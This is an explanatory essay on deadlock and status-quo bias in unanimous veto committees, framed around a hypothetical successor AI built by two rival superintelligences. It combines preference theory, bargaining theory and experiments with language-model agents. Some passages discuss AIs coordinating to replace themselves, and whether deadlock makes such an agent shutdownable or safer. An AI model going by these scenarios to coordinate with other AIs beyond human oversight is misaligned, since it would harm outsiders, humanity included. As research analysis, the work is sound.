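# Deadlock, status-quo bias and inaction in committees of agents that must agree unanimously

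## What a unanimous committee of agents is, and what is claimed about it

A unanimous committee is a group that makes a change only if no member vetoes it. International bodies in which any state can block a decision work this way. The committee discussed here would exist inside a single machine. Suppose two AI systems with different goals, both far more capable than people, build one successor to replace them instead of fighting. Each AI leaves a part of itself in the successor, with its original goal unchanged and the power to veto anything the successor might do. When the goals conflict, one part or the other will use its veto, and the successor may end up doing nothing.

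Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs may do better to merge than to trade, because trading requires them to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe two rival AIs handing over to a compromise successor called Consensus-1. Dai's merged AI has one combined goal, which makes it very different from an agent in which each side keeps a veto. How often would an agent with vetoes do nothing? Would its inaction make it lose to faster rivals, lead it to rewrite its own rules, or make it safer to live with?

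### Members, vetoes and defaults

A subagent is a part of a larger agent, with its own goals and a say in what the larger agent does. Theorists usually represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A veto is the power to block a proposal alone. In political science, Tsebelis (1995) defined a related concept, the veto player, in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. A veto player is an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis argued that the potential for change shrinks as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move apart.

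The status quo is the state of affairs when someone makes a proposal. The default is what happens if no proposal passes. The two are often the same, as in the following invented example. The successor controls a tract of land. One of its two subagents has the goal of building telescopes, and the other has the goal of growing forest. The numbers are the subagents' utilities.

| Option | Telescope member | Forest member | What happens |
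|---|---|---|---|
| Default: leave the land as it is | 10 | 10 | |
| A: telescopes on bare rock, trees on good soil | 16 | 15 | Passes |
| B: telescopes almost everywhere | 26 | 7 | Forest member vetoes |
| C: trees almost everywhere | 6 | 20 | Telescope member vetoes |
| D: trees on good soil, bare rock left alone | 10 | 18 | Passes if the telescope member, which loses nothing, lets it through |

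A proposal is a mutual gain if it leaves every member better off than the default. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tests for this by counting the members whose payoff would be strictly higher under the proposal than if the vote failed. Proposal A is a mutual gain because it makes both members better off, while B, C and D each benefit only one.

A committee can adopt Proposal D if its rule is to act unless somebody objects, but not if every member must want the change. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) also distinguishes non-opposition from unanimous assent. Under the definition used here, a unanimous committee can adopt a proposal as long as no member vetoes it.

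Suppose a drought is coming that will cut the forest member's utility to 6 unless the committee acts. The status quo still gives that member 10, but the default now gives it 6. The member therefore has reason to accept B, which gives it 7, though it would have vetoed B in a wet year. A veto protects a member only against proposals worse than the default, so it gives little protection when the default is bad.

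Status-quo bias is a tendency to keep the current state because it is current, rather than for its merits. The committee in the table has this bias although neither member does. If B is in force, the telescope member vetoes a move to A, which would cut its utility from 26 to 16. If C is in force, the forest member also vetoes a move to A. So the committee keeps B if it starts with B and C if it starts with C, even though each member ranks the options the same way in both cases.

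### Three reasons why a committee may not act

A committee is deadlocked when the default prevails even though at least one member wants a change. If all the members like the default best, the committee is inactive but not deadlocked. Deadlock has at least three possible causes, and the remedy for one may be useless against another.

There may be no mutual gain available. Without A and D, every proposal left in the table would be vetoed. In a standard model of political bargaining by Romer and Rosenthal, restated in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), whether a mutual gain exists depends on the parties' ideal policies. A legislature proposes a policy, represented by a number from zero upwards, and an executive either accepts it or vetoes it and leaves policy at zero. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its own ideal. If the executive's ideal is 3, it gains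 from any policy between 0 and 6, because all of these are closer to 3 than zero is. If the legislature's ideal is 10, it gains from any policy between 0 and 20. Policies between 0 and 6 are then mutual gains, while those from 6 to 20 help only the legislature. But if the executive's ideal is below zero, there are no mutual gains, because the executive prefers zero to any higher policy. Cleverer members would not change this if the goals and options stayed the same.

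The options may change. Suppose the successor controls two tracts like the one in the table, and utilities add up across them. Plan B on one tract and plan C on the other gives the telescope member 32 and the forest member 27, while leaving both tracts alone gives each of them 20. Either plan by itself would be vetoed, but both members gain from the package. Whether a mutual gain exists therefore depends on which proposals are listed, and whoever draws up the list has some power over that.

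A committee can also fail to adopt an available plan that would benefit every member, which is a missed agreement. Ali gives a clear example from bargaining games between three groups. The same language model acted as the representative of every group, and in each role it had orders to win as much as it could for that group alone. In one game, a failed vote paid the first group 41 points and the other two 42 each. The second group's representative requested a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, which was better for all three groups. The first representative, who alone chose what went to a vote, instead offered a plan that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. A fourth plan, paying 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer more than the requested plan and still left the others better off than the fallback. The first representative's choice of proposal caused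 the deadlock, though someone who saw only the votes would blame the second.

Finally, the procedure itself can stall. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of language-model agents tried to settle on one number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement, and most failures were runs that stalled or timed out. The groups were not strictly unanimous committees, since a run stopped once two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, and both models were small. Still, agreement often failed even though the agents had no conflicting goals. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason to think the procedure is at fault. In a related game, prompted models failed to agree even where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm can succeed. Adding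 established consensus filters, which are fixed rules for handling the agents' messages, restored agreement on fully connected networks.

These cases look alike to an observer who sees only that nothing happened. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know the members' utilities and have a record of what they proposed, and much of the evidence about vetoes lacks one or the other.

### The alternative: one agent with a weighted sum

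The two AIs could instead build a successor that contains no committee and chooses whichever option has the highest weighted sum of their utilities (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂). This is what Dai meant by merging. In Scott Alexander's version, quoted on the reference page *Values handshakes*, an AI that wants paperclips meets an AI that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war with 60% probability, so they replace themselves with one AI that pursues a 60–40 mix of the two goals.

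A weighted-sum agent never deadlocks, because it gives every option a single total and picks the highest, with a coin flip to settle ties. If the weights are positive, it also never prefers the default to a mutual gain, because a change that raises both utilities also raises their weighted sum. Like any agent, it can still overlook a plan that would produce such a gain.

The members give up their protection against ending up below their defaults. With equal weights, the best option in the table is B, at 26 + 7 = 33, ahead of A at 31, and it leaves the forest member below its default. The agent picks A only if the forest member's share of the weight is between five-ninths and two-thirds. It picks B below that range and C above it. The choice of weights at the founding therefore settles conflicts that a committee would face one at a time, and how two AIs would agree on the weights is a separate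 problem.

There is a good theoretical case for the weighted sum, but it assumes that the parties share the same beliefs. Harsanyi proved that, if they do, any policy that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another maximises some fixed weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when beliefs differ. In its example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will turn out red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If their robot promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to a certain half. No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can keep such a promise, because the weights have to shift towards whichever party predicted better. Two AIs that disagree about the facts would thus want a more complicated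 successor than Dai described, though still one without vetoes.

Agreeing to join a merger is also a weaker condition than holding a veto inside it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a group of agents "unanimously compositional" when each member's expected welfare is at least as high under the group's pooled beliefs as under the member's own. A member could meet that condition and still lose many individual decisions. A veto applies to every decision separately, so it protects the member each time but also creates the risk of deadlock.

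### Three claims about deadlock

According to the competition claim, deadlock makes the merged agent uncompetitive because rivals with one goal act while the committee waits. In 2019 Dai argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of its competitiveness. If so, an agent whose own members cannot coordinate starts at a disadvantage. The competition claim would be weaker if unanimous committees with strongly opposed members decided about as fast and as well as a single decision-maker on the same tasks, or if the members seldom disagreed about anything that matters in a competition. For example, the telescope member and the forest member want different things from the land, but both may want to keep a third party off it.

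The restructuring claim is that deadlock pushes the merged agent to change its own rules. Its main source, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), argues that members with vetoes have an incentive to sign contracts with one another until the group behaves like a single maximiser of one utility function. Wentworth had earlier defended nearly the opposite view, that a committee that refuses to trade in either direction is not necessarily wasting anything. A committee that had the power to change its rules, knew it was repeatedly missing agreements, and still kept the veto would be evidence against the restructuring claim. Such cases are plausible because, if the veto also covers rule changes, any member can block them.

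The safety claim is that deadlock makes the merged agent safer or more predictable, because the agent does less and what it does harms none of its members. Interest in this claim comes partly from a proposal by Elliot Thornley, which Wentworth and Lorell mention, to build AI that people can shut down by giving it preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. The claim would be weaker if the actions of unanimous committees depended heavily on the order in which proposals arrive, or if the changes they agreed on often harmed outsiders, who include humanity unless someone makes it a member. It would also be weaker where the default is dangerous.

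The three claims depend on one another. If a deadlocked agent restructures itself quickly, it soon stops being a committee, and the claims that a committee is slow and safe no longer apply to it. If it does not restructure, it could be both safe and uncompetitive, but then its safety would do little good once a less cautious rival had overtaken it.

### Why evidence about people and present models comes into it

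No merged superintelligence exists yet, so the only unanimous committees that can be observed are made up of people, in laboratories, parliaments and international bodies, or of present language models. How far their behaviour carries over to a superintelligence depends a good deal on why they failed to act. If no available option would have benefited every member, the members' abilities do not explain the failure, and the result should hold for any members with the same goals, options and default. If the members missed a deal that would have benefited them all, it is harder to judge whether the result carries over. Abler members ought to find more of these deals, but they might also be better at hiding from each other what they would accept. A stall among small language models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could presumably adopt a better procedure.

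Unlike merged AIs, people also cannot inspect each other's goals or rewrite their own. Dai expected merging AIs to check, while building their successor, that it would pursue the goal they agreed on. Human committees may therefore miss agreements that merged AIs would reach. Language models are more like the hypothetical AIs than people are, but in Ali's games one model played all three representatives, and their only goals came from their instructions.

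## Preference theory: why a committee with vetoes keeps what it has

Economists usually assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. A committee that must agree unanimously violates this assumption when one member prefers X and another prefers Y, because the committee neither ranks the two nor treats them as equal. The mathematical results about incomplete preferences depend only on the members' rankings and the veto rule, so they apply to a merged superintelligence for as long as it keeps that rule.

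### The pizza committee

Wentworth's earlier defence of committees with vetoes used pizza as its example. One member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Each consents to any swap that does not lower its own utility. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni, mushrooms or both, and it will swap a pizza with either topping alone for one with both. But it will not swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse.

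Wentworth drew these preferences as a graph, with arrows pointing from each pizza to the ones the committee would accept in its place. No path of arrows connects pepperoni and mushroom. The graph is also acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting pizza.

Wentworth's main result is the converse, that any acyclic preferences over finitely many options are exactly the preferences of some unanimous committee. The committee has one member for each way of listing the options so that every arrow points up the list, and each member's list is its ranking. At least one such list always exists when there are no cycles. If no path connects X and Y, one list has X above Y and another has Y above X. The members therefore all accept any swap that follows the arrows, and at least one vetoes any other swap.

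Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that will do this the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for the pizza committee, but it can grow with the number of toppings. Suppose there are four toppings and eight pizzas, four with a single topping and four with every topping but one. The committee accepts any switch that only adds toppings and rejects any switch that loses one. It therefore has no preference between onions alone and everything except onions, so some member must veto switching from the first to the second.

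That member cannot also rank pepperoni alone above everything-but-pepperoni, because its ranking would then be circular. It ranks onions alone above everything-but-onions, which includes pepperoni and so ranks at least as high as pepperoni alone. Pepperoni alone would in turn rank above everything-but-pepperoni, which includes onions and so ranks at least as high as onions alone. Each of the four toppings therefore needs a different member, and the committee needs four members. With infinitely many options, the number of members may be infinite too.

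The result is about behaviour, so it does not show that every agent with gaps in its preferences has subagents inside it. An agent might leave two options unranked because it lacks information or has not had time to think. The successor AI is a simpler case, because its members and their vetoes exist by design.

### Why nobody can lead the committee round in a losing circle

Philosophers often test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit someone who holds them. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the standard case of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person will pay a little for each swap until they are back with the item they started with, which they could have kept for free.

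A unanimous committee is immune to money pumps, in which a trader offers a series of swaps that would end with the option the committee started with, minus one cent. Every swap the committee accepts leaves each member's utility at least as high as before, so no series of accepted swaps can leave a member worse off than at the start. If at least one member cares about the cent, losing it would make that member worse off, so some member must veto one of the swaps.

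An agent with a gap in its preferences protects itself from repeated losses by refusing to swap between unranked options. The gap alone doesn't protect it. If the agent swapped freely between such options, it could give up pepperoni for mushroom, then pay a cent to swap back, over and over.

This also distinguishes keeping the current option from indifference. An indifferent agent will switch for any small bonus. Suppose the telescope and forest members have plan B in force, and the telescope member values B at 26 and plan C at 6. If someone offers them C plus a bonus worth 1 to each member, the telescope member still vetoes it, because 7 is less than 26. The committee would switch only if the bonus were worth at least 20 to that member.

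A committee that nobody can exploit may still reach different outcomes depending on the order of proposals. Suppose the land committee starts at its default, worth 10 to each member. If the first proposal is A, worth 16 to the telescope member and 15 to the forest member, both accept it. If the first proposal is D, worth 10 to the telescope member and 18 to the forest member, the telescope member loses nothing and may let it pass. The forest member will then veto A, because A is worth less to it than D.

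The committee's decisions can also depend on facts hidden from outsiders. Wentworth's example was a market, in which traders exchange goods only when neither side loses. The market's response to an offer depends on who owns what, which an outsider cannot tell from prices alone. In a merged AI, the hidden facts might be the resources each member controls or promises the members have made to each other. Two copies of the AI could then make different decisions in what looks like the same situation.

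### The older economics of incomplete preferences

Doubts about completeness are as old as modern utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether the assumption was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed a theory without the assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, and found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how a rational agent ought to choose.

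Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with the agent's preferences wherever the agent has any. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) noted that the theorem holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, as is the case for a committee with finitely many members.

A single utility function cannot represent the preferences of a committee with vetoes. The weighted sum of the members' utilities agrees with the committee whenever the committee has a preference, but it also ranks B against C, where the committee has none. The sum alone is therefore not enough to work out which swaps the members would block. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) solved this in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* by using a set of utility functions instead of one.

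Their theorem covers choices between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, which Wentworth's argument about pizza did not. It needs two main assumptions. Under independence, an agent that prefers lottery p to lottery q still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both. Under continuity, a ranking that holds all the way along a converging series of lotteries also holds at its limit. If the set of prizes is compact, as any finite set is, then preferences that meet these conditions have a set U of utility functions such that

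p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) reads this kind of formula as unanimity among several complete preferences. Each function in U is, in effect, a member with a veto.

A committee can agree on more options if it allows lotteries. Each member would veto one of plans B and C in favor of leaving the land alone. But a fair coin toss between the two plans gives the telescope member an expected utility of (26 + 6)/2 = 16 and the forest member (7 + 20)/2 = 13.5. Both prefer that to the default of 10, provided the committee carries out the result.

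The paper also shows how far the set of utilities is unique, which matters when a committee adds members. If a two-member committee adds a third member whose utility is the average of the other two, the new member's veto makes no difference, because any change the other two accept leaves the average at least as high as before. New members make a committee more rigid only if they object to changes that all the existing members would accept.

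McCarthy and colleagues found that in any space of options with uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy independence and a standard form of continuity, yet no set of ordinary utility functions of this kind represents them. This means that not all such preferences can be described as committees, but it does not affect an agent that was built as one.

### Bewley's inertia

Incomplete preferences make an agent keep what it has only when combined with a further assumption. Bewley (2002) added one, called inertia, in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. Under inertia, the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers the alternative to the status quo.

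Bewley considered a single person who cannot put exact odds on events. The person has a range of probability estimates, and prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected value under every estimate. Suppose the estimates of the chance of rain tomorrow run from 30% to 60%, and a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. The person will buy the ticket for less than 30 cents, sell it for more than 60 cents, and do nothing at prices in between. The person acts like a committee whose members each have a veto and want the same thing, but disagree only about the facts.

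Bewley explicitly treated inertia as an extra assumption, one that is consistent with rationality but not implied by it. The assumption prevents money pumps. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, similarly argues that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid harm by keeping the status quo until a clear improvement appears. Whether a person shows inertia is an empirical question, but in a committee that must agree unanimously, the veto rule produces inertia.

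Behavioural economists often explain status-quo bias by letting people's preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objected that this treats one person as a different agent after every trade, so nobody can judge whether the trade made the person better off. Incomplete preferences that never change can explain the same behaviour. The land committee, for example, keeps whichever plan is in force, but we can still say exactly how much each member would gain or lose from a change.

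Inertia can leave an agent worse off when it could have foreseen an offer. In an example from Bewley, a person will earn either 3 or 5 later and can borrow against that income now. The person's estimates of the chance of low income range from 1/6 to 1/3. There is also a small chance that, before the income arrives, someone will offer insurance that pays the person two units if income is low and requires the person to pay one unit if it is high.

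If the person ignores that possibility, borrowing 2 is a reasonable choice. When the insurance offer arrives, buying it looks bad under the most optimistic estimate, so the person declines. But it would have been better under every estimate to plan at the start to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it became available. Similarly, a committee that votes on each proposal as it arrives can miss gains for all its members that it would have found by voting on whole plans. A superintelligence could presumably look further ahead than a person and would lose less in this way.

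### How quickly consent becomes rare

So far the theory identifies which changes a committee will accept, but not how common they are. As a simple model, suppose each of n members gains from a proposal with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The proposal passes only if every member gains, which happens with probability (1/2)ⁿ, or 25% for two members, about 3% for five and about 0.1% for ten.

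Independence is a strong assumption, since members with similar goals will often gain from the same proposals and members with opposed goals seldom will. For two members, suppose their gains are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r. The probability that both gain is then

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

The formula follows from a geometric picture in which each proposal is an arrow pointing in a random direction on a sheet of paper. Each member has a favourite direction and gains if the arrow points within 90° of it. If the angle between the two members' favourite directions is θ, the directions that benefit both cover an angle of 180° − θ, so the probability that both gain is (180° − θ)/360°. The correlation between their gains is the cosine of θ, and substituting this gives the formula.

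| Correlation between the members' gains | Probability that a random proposal passes | Average number of proposals until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1/6 | 6 |
| −0.9 | 0.072 | 14 |
| −0.99 | 0.023 | 44 |
| −1 | 0 | none ever passes |

Consent becomes rarer as two members' interests diverge, but it disappears only when their interests are exactly opposed. Even when their interests have a correlation of −0.99, about one random proposal in 44 benefits both members.

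These probabilities therefore describe a committee that considers whatever proposals come along. They are not the chance that a merged superintelligence acts, because capable members would search for proposals that could pass. A member that knows the other's goals can discard proposals the other would veto before anyone votes. Even random search can succeed if proposals take little effort to evaluate. Twenty members with independent interests would need about a million random proposals on average to find one that benefits them all, which is far more than a parliament could consider but might be easy for a machine.

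Members who keep searching for mutual gains and adopting those they find stop only when none are left. Geometrically, as the members use up these gains, the two favourite directions move further apart until they are exactly opposite. The correlation is then −1, and no proposal passes. A committee that vetoes every proposal may therefore have already adopted all the mutual gains available to it.

If the utilities are smooth, there is also some set of weights at which a weighted-sum agent would see no first-order gain from a small change at that point. The searching committee and the weighted-sum agent may then differ more in how they divide the gains than in how much they leave undone. All this assumes that members adopt the gains they find. If each member holds out for the gain that suits it best, they may adopt none, and preference theory is of little help in analysing that outcome.

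### Choosing when there is nothing to keep

Readers of Wentworth's argument pointed out that the rule "keep what you have unless nobody objects to a change" gives no answer when the committee must choose between two options it doesn't have. If the committee would pick pepperoni when offered both pizzas, but would refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni, then its choice depends on how someone presents the situation. One reader asked how close the committee has to get to the mushroom pizza to "have" it.

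The problem arises even when both options are good for everyone. Suppose the land committee can choose plan A, worth 16 to the telescope member and 15 to the forest member, or a new plan E, worth 13 and 19. Both plans beat the default of 10 for both members, so either would pass if proposed alone. If both are proposed together, the telescope member wants A and the forest member wants E. The committee will then keep whichever plan it adopts.

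Wentworth replied that the system's internal workings, rather than its preferences, determine the choice. Preferences also leave the outcome open in a market where many different trades would benefit everyone, so economists add further assumptions, such as a single price for all buyers, to narrow it down. Bewley accepted a similar limit on the theory of inertia, which identifies the choices that no alternative beats but not which of them a person will make. Two people with identical preferences might choose differently and then both refuse to switch.

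When unanimity doesn't settle a choice, a designer could have the committee toss a coin, take proposals in a fixed order, or judge each option by how the worst-off member does under it. Of the two plans, the worst-off rule selects A, because the worst-off member gets 15 under A and 13 under E. Bewley discusses a related rule by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which an agent with several probability estimates judges a gamble by the least favourable one.

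But applying the worst-off rule to every decision would abolish the veto. With E already in force, the committee would move to A, leaving the forest member 4 worse off. To keep the veto, the founders would have to confine the rule to choices between new options, and then decide when an option stops being new. The rule also requires a common scale for comparing the members' utilities, which a veto does not.

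### Defining the default in a changing world

Most of the world changes while a committee argues. Forests grow, machines wear out and rivals move, so a committee that adopts no proposal will still find itself in a new situation. Someone has to define what the AI does until the committee agrees, and the choice of definition can determine which members get their way.

Suppose the land committee has adopted plan A and is halfway through building the telescopes when it discovers that the dust is killing young trees. Finishing would now be worth 16 to the telescope member and 8 to the forest member, while stopping would be worth 11 and 13 respectively. With the same members, goals and half-built site, the default determines which member can block the other. If the default is to carry on with the agreed plan, the telescope member can veto stopping. If the default is for the machines to stand idle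 until both members approve the next step, the forest member can veto finishing.

Bewley faced this problem even with a single person, and asked what the status quo means for someone choosing a plan for a whole lifetime. The paper gives three versions of inertia, which differ over what counts as a new option. In the strictest, the starting point is planned behaviour, and after an event the agent had given no chance of happening, it changes its plan only if the new plan is better under all its probability estimates. The second also covers new options that the agent expected, which it uses only if doing so is an improvement. The third is a looser rule for agents that cannot plan for everything, and Bewley thought it was probably the one to use in practice.

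Treating the agreed plan as the default makes agreements harder to undo. Suppose the members toss a coin between plans B and C, and it comes up B. The forest member now expects 7 instead of 10. If the default is still to leave the land alone, the forest member can veto B, and the telescope member would do the same if the coin came up C. The toss would be worthless, and both members would know this beforehand. If the result of the toss becomes the default, neither can back out without the other's consent.

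The disadvantage is that the committee may go on carrying out a plan that no longer suits the circumstances. Under this definition, a deadlocked AI could still be building, trading or expanding under an old agreement that one member now wants to end. A member whose only task was to veto plans that would stop people from switching the AI off would likewise be unable to veto a plan already in force.

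The committee cannot settle the matter by voting alone, because the vote would need a default in case it failed. The parties that build the successor would have to choose that default, and they would have reason to disagree, since each definition of it favours some members over others. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what to do in many circumstances. Bewley doubted that more computing power would make such plans complete, because he thought people's plans are limited by their imagination. A superintelligence might well foresee more than Bewley's planner could, but its founders would still need a default for whatever they had failed to imagine.

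## Bargaining theory: when deals end a deadlock and when they fail

When a member vetoes a plan, the others can offer it something in return for its agreement. In the land committee, the forest member would veto plan B, which puts telescopes almost everywhere, because the plan cuts its utility from 10 to 7. But the plan raises the telescope member's utility from 10 to 26. If the telescope member also gives the forest member computing time that each of them values at 5, the telescope member ends up with 21 and the forest member with 12, so both prefer the deal to the default.

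### Buying consent

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, made the general case for such deals with the example of a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray and trample the crop. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year, and three destroy $6. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer costs the cattle-raiser $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, so the cattle-raiser gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 after other costs. The law affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd. Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing.

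With side payments, the land committee would likewise adopt plan B wherever it started, because B has the highest total utility. Suppose plan C, with trees almost everywhere, is in force and gives the telescope member 6 and the forest member 20. If the committee moves to B, the telescope member gains 20 and the forest member loses 13, so any payment between 13 and 20 from the telescope member to the forest member makes both better off. Without payments, the committee would keep C. Payments therefore remove the status-quo bias from the choice of plan, but the starting point still affects how well each member does. The forest member gets at least 20 if C was in force, but perhaps barely 10 if the land was idle.

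Such deals require something that one member can give and the other values. Money usually serves this purpose in human negotiations, including mergers and labour contracts, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. The members of a merged AI might have no separate budgets, but they could still trade decisions, for example by giving one tract to telescopes and another to trees, or use lotteries.

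Suppose B and C are the only plans available, and the committee adopts B with probability p and C otherwise. The telescope member expects 6 + 20p and the forest member expects 20 − 13p. Both expect more than 10 if p is between 20% and about 77%, so they agree that they should choose by lottery. Within that range, though, the telescope member wants p as high as possible and the forest member wants it as low as possible.

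### What a veto costs

Buchanan and Tullock analysed the cost of such disagreements in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider a person who must choose a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The person faces two kinds of cost, and both depend on how many members must agree before the group acts.

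External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to a person. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident can order street repairs at the town's expense, the town will repair too many streets, because whoever places the order pays only a small part of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would harm them.

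Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, plus the value of deals the group never makes. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much, the others can find someone else to make up the majority. Under unanimity they can't, so each member has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)", and the most stubborn members do best.

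The person should choose the rule that minimises the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock thought this rule would usually require less than unanimity, except where a decision could severely harm a member, such as by taking their property. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity. Useful changes that harm some members could still pass, because the winners could compensate the losers. For instance, the neighbours of a smoky factory could pay a tax that subsidises its smoke filter.

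A merged AI with 20 members could let any 19 of them approve a decision, so that no single member could hold out for more. A merged AI with two members has no such option, because the only alternative to unanimity is to let one member act alone. Yet Buchanan and Tullock were most hopeful about groups of two. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they thought it reasonably certain that two rational parties would eventually make every deal that benefits both, because a failed attempt leaves them with the same reason to try again. In larger groups, each member is less responsible for a failure and more reluctant to concede.

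Even two parties might put more effort into bargaining than the agreement is worth. Buchanan and Tullock suggested that the parties could reduce this effort by trading in small steps, because each trade leaves less to fight over and so less reason to bluff about the next. For example, the land committee could settle one field at a time.

### When members hide what they want

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if two parties can hide how much they value something, they will miss some worthwhile deals under any bargaining procedure.

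In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows its own valuation but only the range and likelihood of the other's. Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the trade. Ideally, the buyer would get the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure achieves this if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible.

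Buyers and sellers can get a better price by lying about their values. A buyer who values the object at 0.8, for example, may act as if it were worth 0.6 to bring the price down. One way to remove this incentive is to charge the buyer the value the seller states and pay the seller the value the buyer states. Neither can then improve its own price by lying. But if the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply the remaining 0.5, which is the entire gain from the trade.

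If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that completes every worthwhile trade needs a subsidy at least this large. The average gain from trade is also 1/6, so the subsidy would cost as much as the trades are worth.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

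The probability of trade under this procedure is ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, or about 28%, although the buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all cases. The expected gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. The parties therefore miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the potential gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. A two-member committee with similar uncertainty would tend to deadlock over small improvements and agree on large ones.

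The result doesn't apply if both parties are certain that a gain exists. If the seller's value is always below 0.5 and the buyer's is always above it, both gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Private information obstructs agreement most when members are unsure whether a mutually beneficial deal exists.

### Why larger groups do worse

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies groups that must make a yes-or-no decision unanimously. It proves that the probability that a group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) lists the conditions behind this result: each member's valuation is private and independent of the others', contributions are voluntary and must cover the cost, and the group can't exclude anyone from the benefits.

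Suppose a group is deciding whether to build a power plant that costs 1 unit per member. Each member values the plant at either 0 or 3, with equal probability, and only that member knows which. Members who value it at 0 will pay nothing, and those who value it at 3 can pretend to be among them to avoid paying. The group can therefore charge a member who reports 3 at most 3 times the amount by which that report raises the probability of building. In a group of 100, one report changes the probability by only a small amount, so the group can't raise enough money.

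| Members | Probability that the plant is worth its cost | Highest achievable probability of building it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the limit for any procedure in which members can refuse to take part and their payments cover the cost on average. Two members lose nothing in this example, but they would miss some worthwhile projects if their values could fall anywhere in a continuous range, as with the buyer and seller.

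Dearden describes what happens when a group drops one of the conditions. If the group can exclude people, members have a reason to admit that they value the project, and an auction-like procedure is nearly efficient in large groups that share a fixed cost. A group that replaces unanimity with majority rule can also fund the project, but it has to take a great deal from the minority. Outside funding also works if it covers the gap between the cost and the sum of the lowest values members might place on the project, which in the power plant example is the whole cost.

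A merger of two AIs would largely avoid the effect of group size, but a merger of hundreds would face it if the members could hide their goals and each kept a veto over shared projects.

### Fear of tomorrow's veto

Members who know each other's preferences perfectly can still block changes that all of them like. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, studied groups whose preferences change over time and whose agreements each stay in force until the members agree on another. A member may then refuse a good change today because it fears that another member will later veto a return to the old policy.

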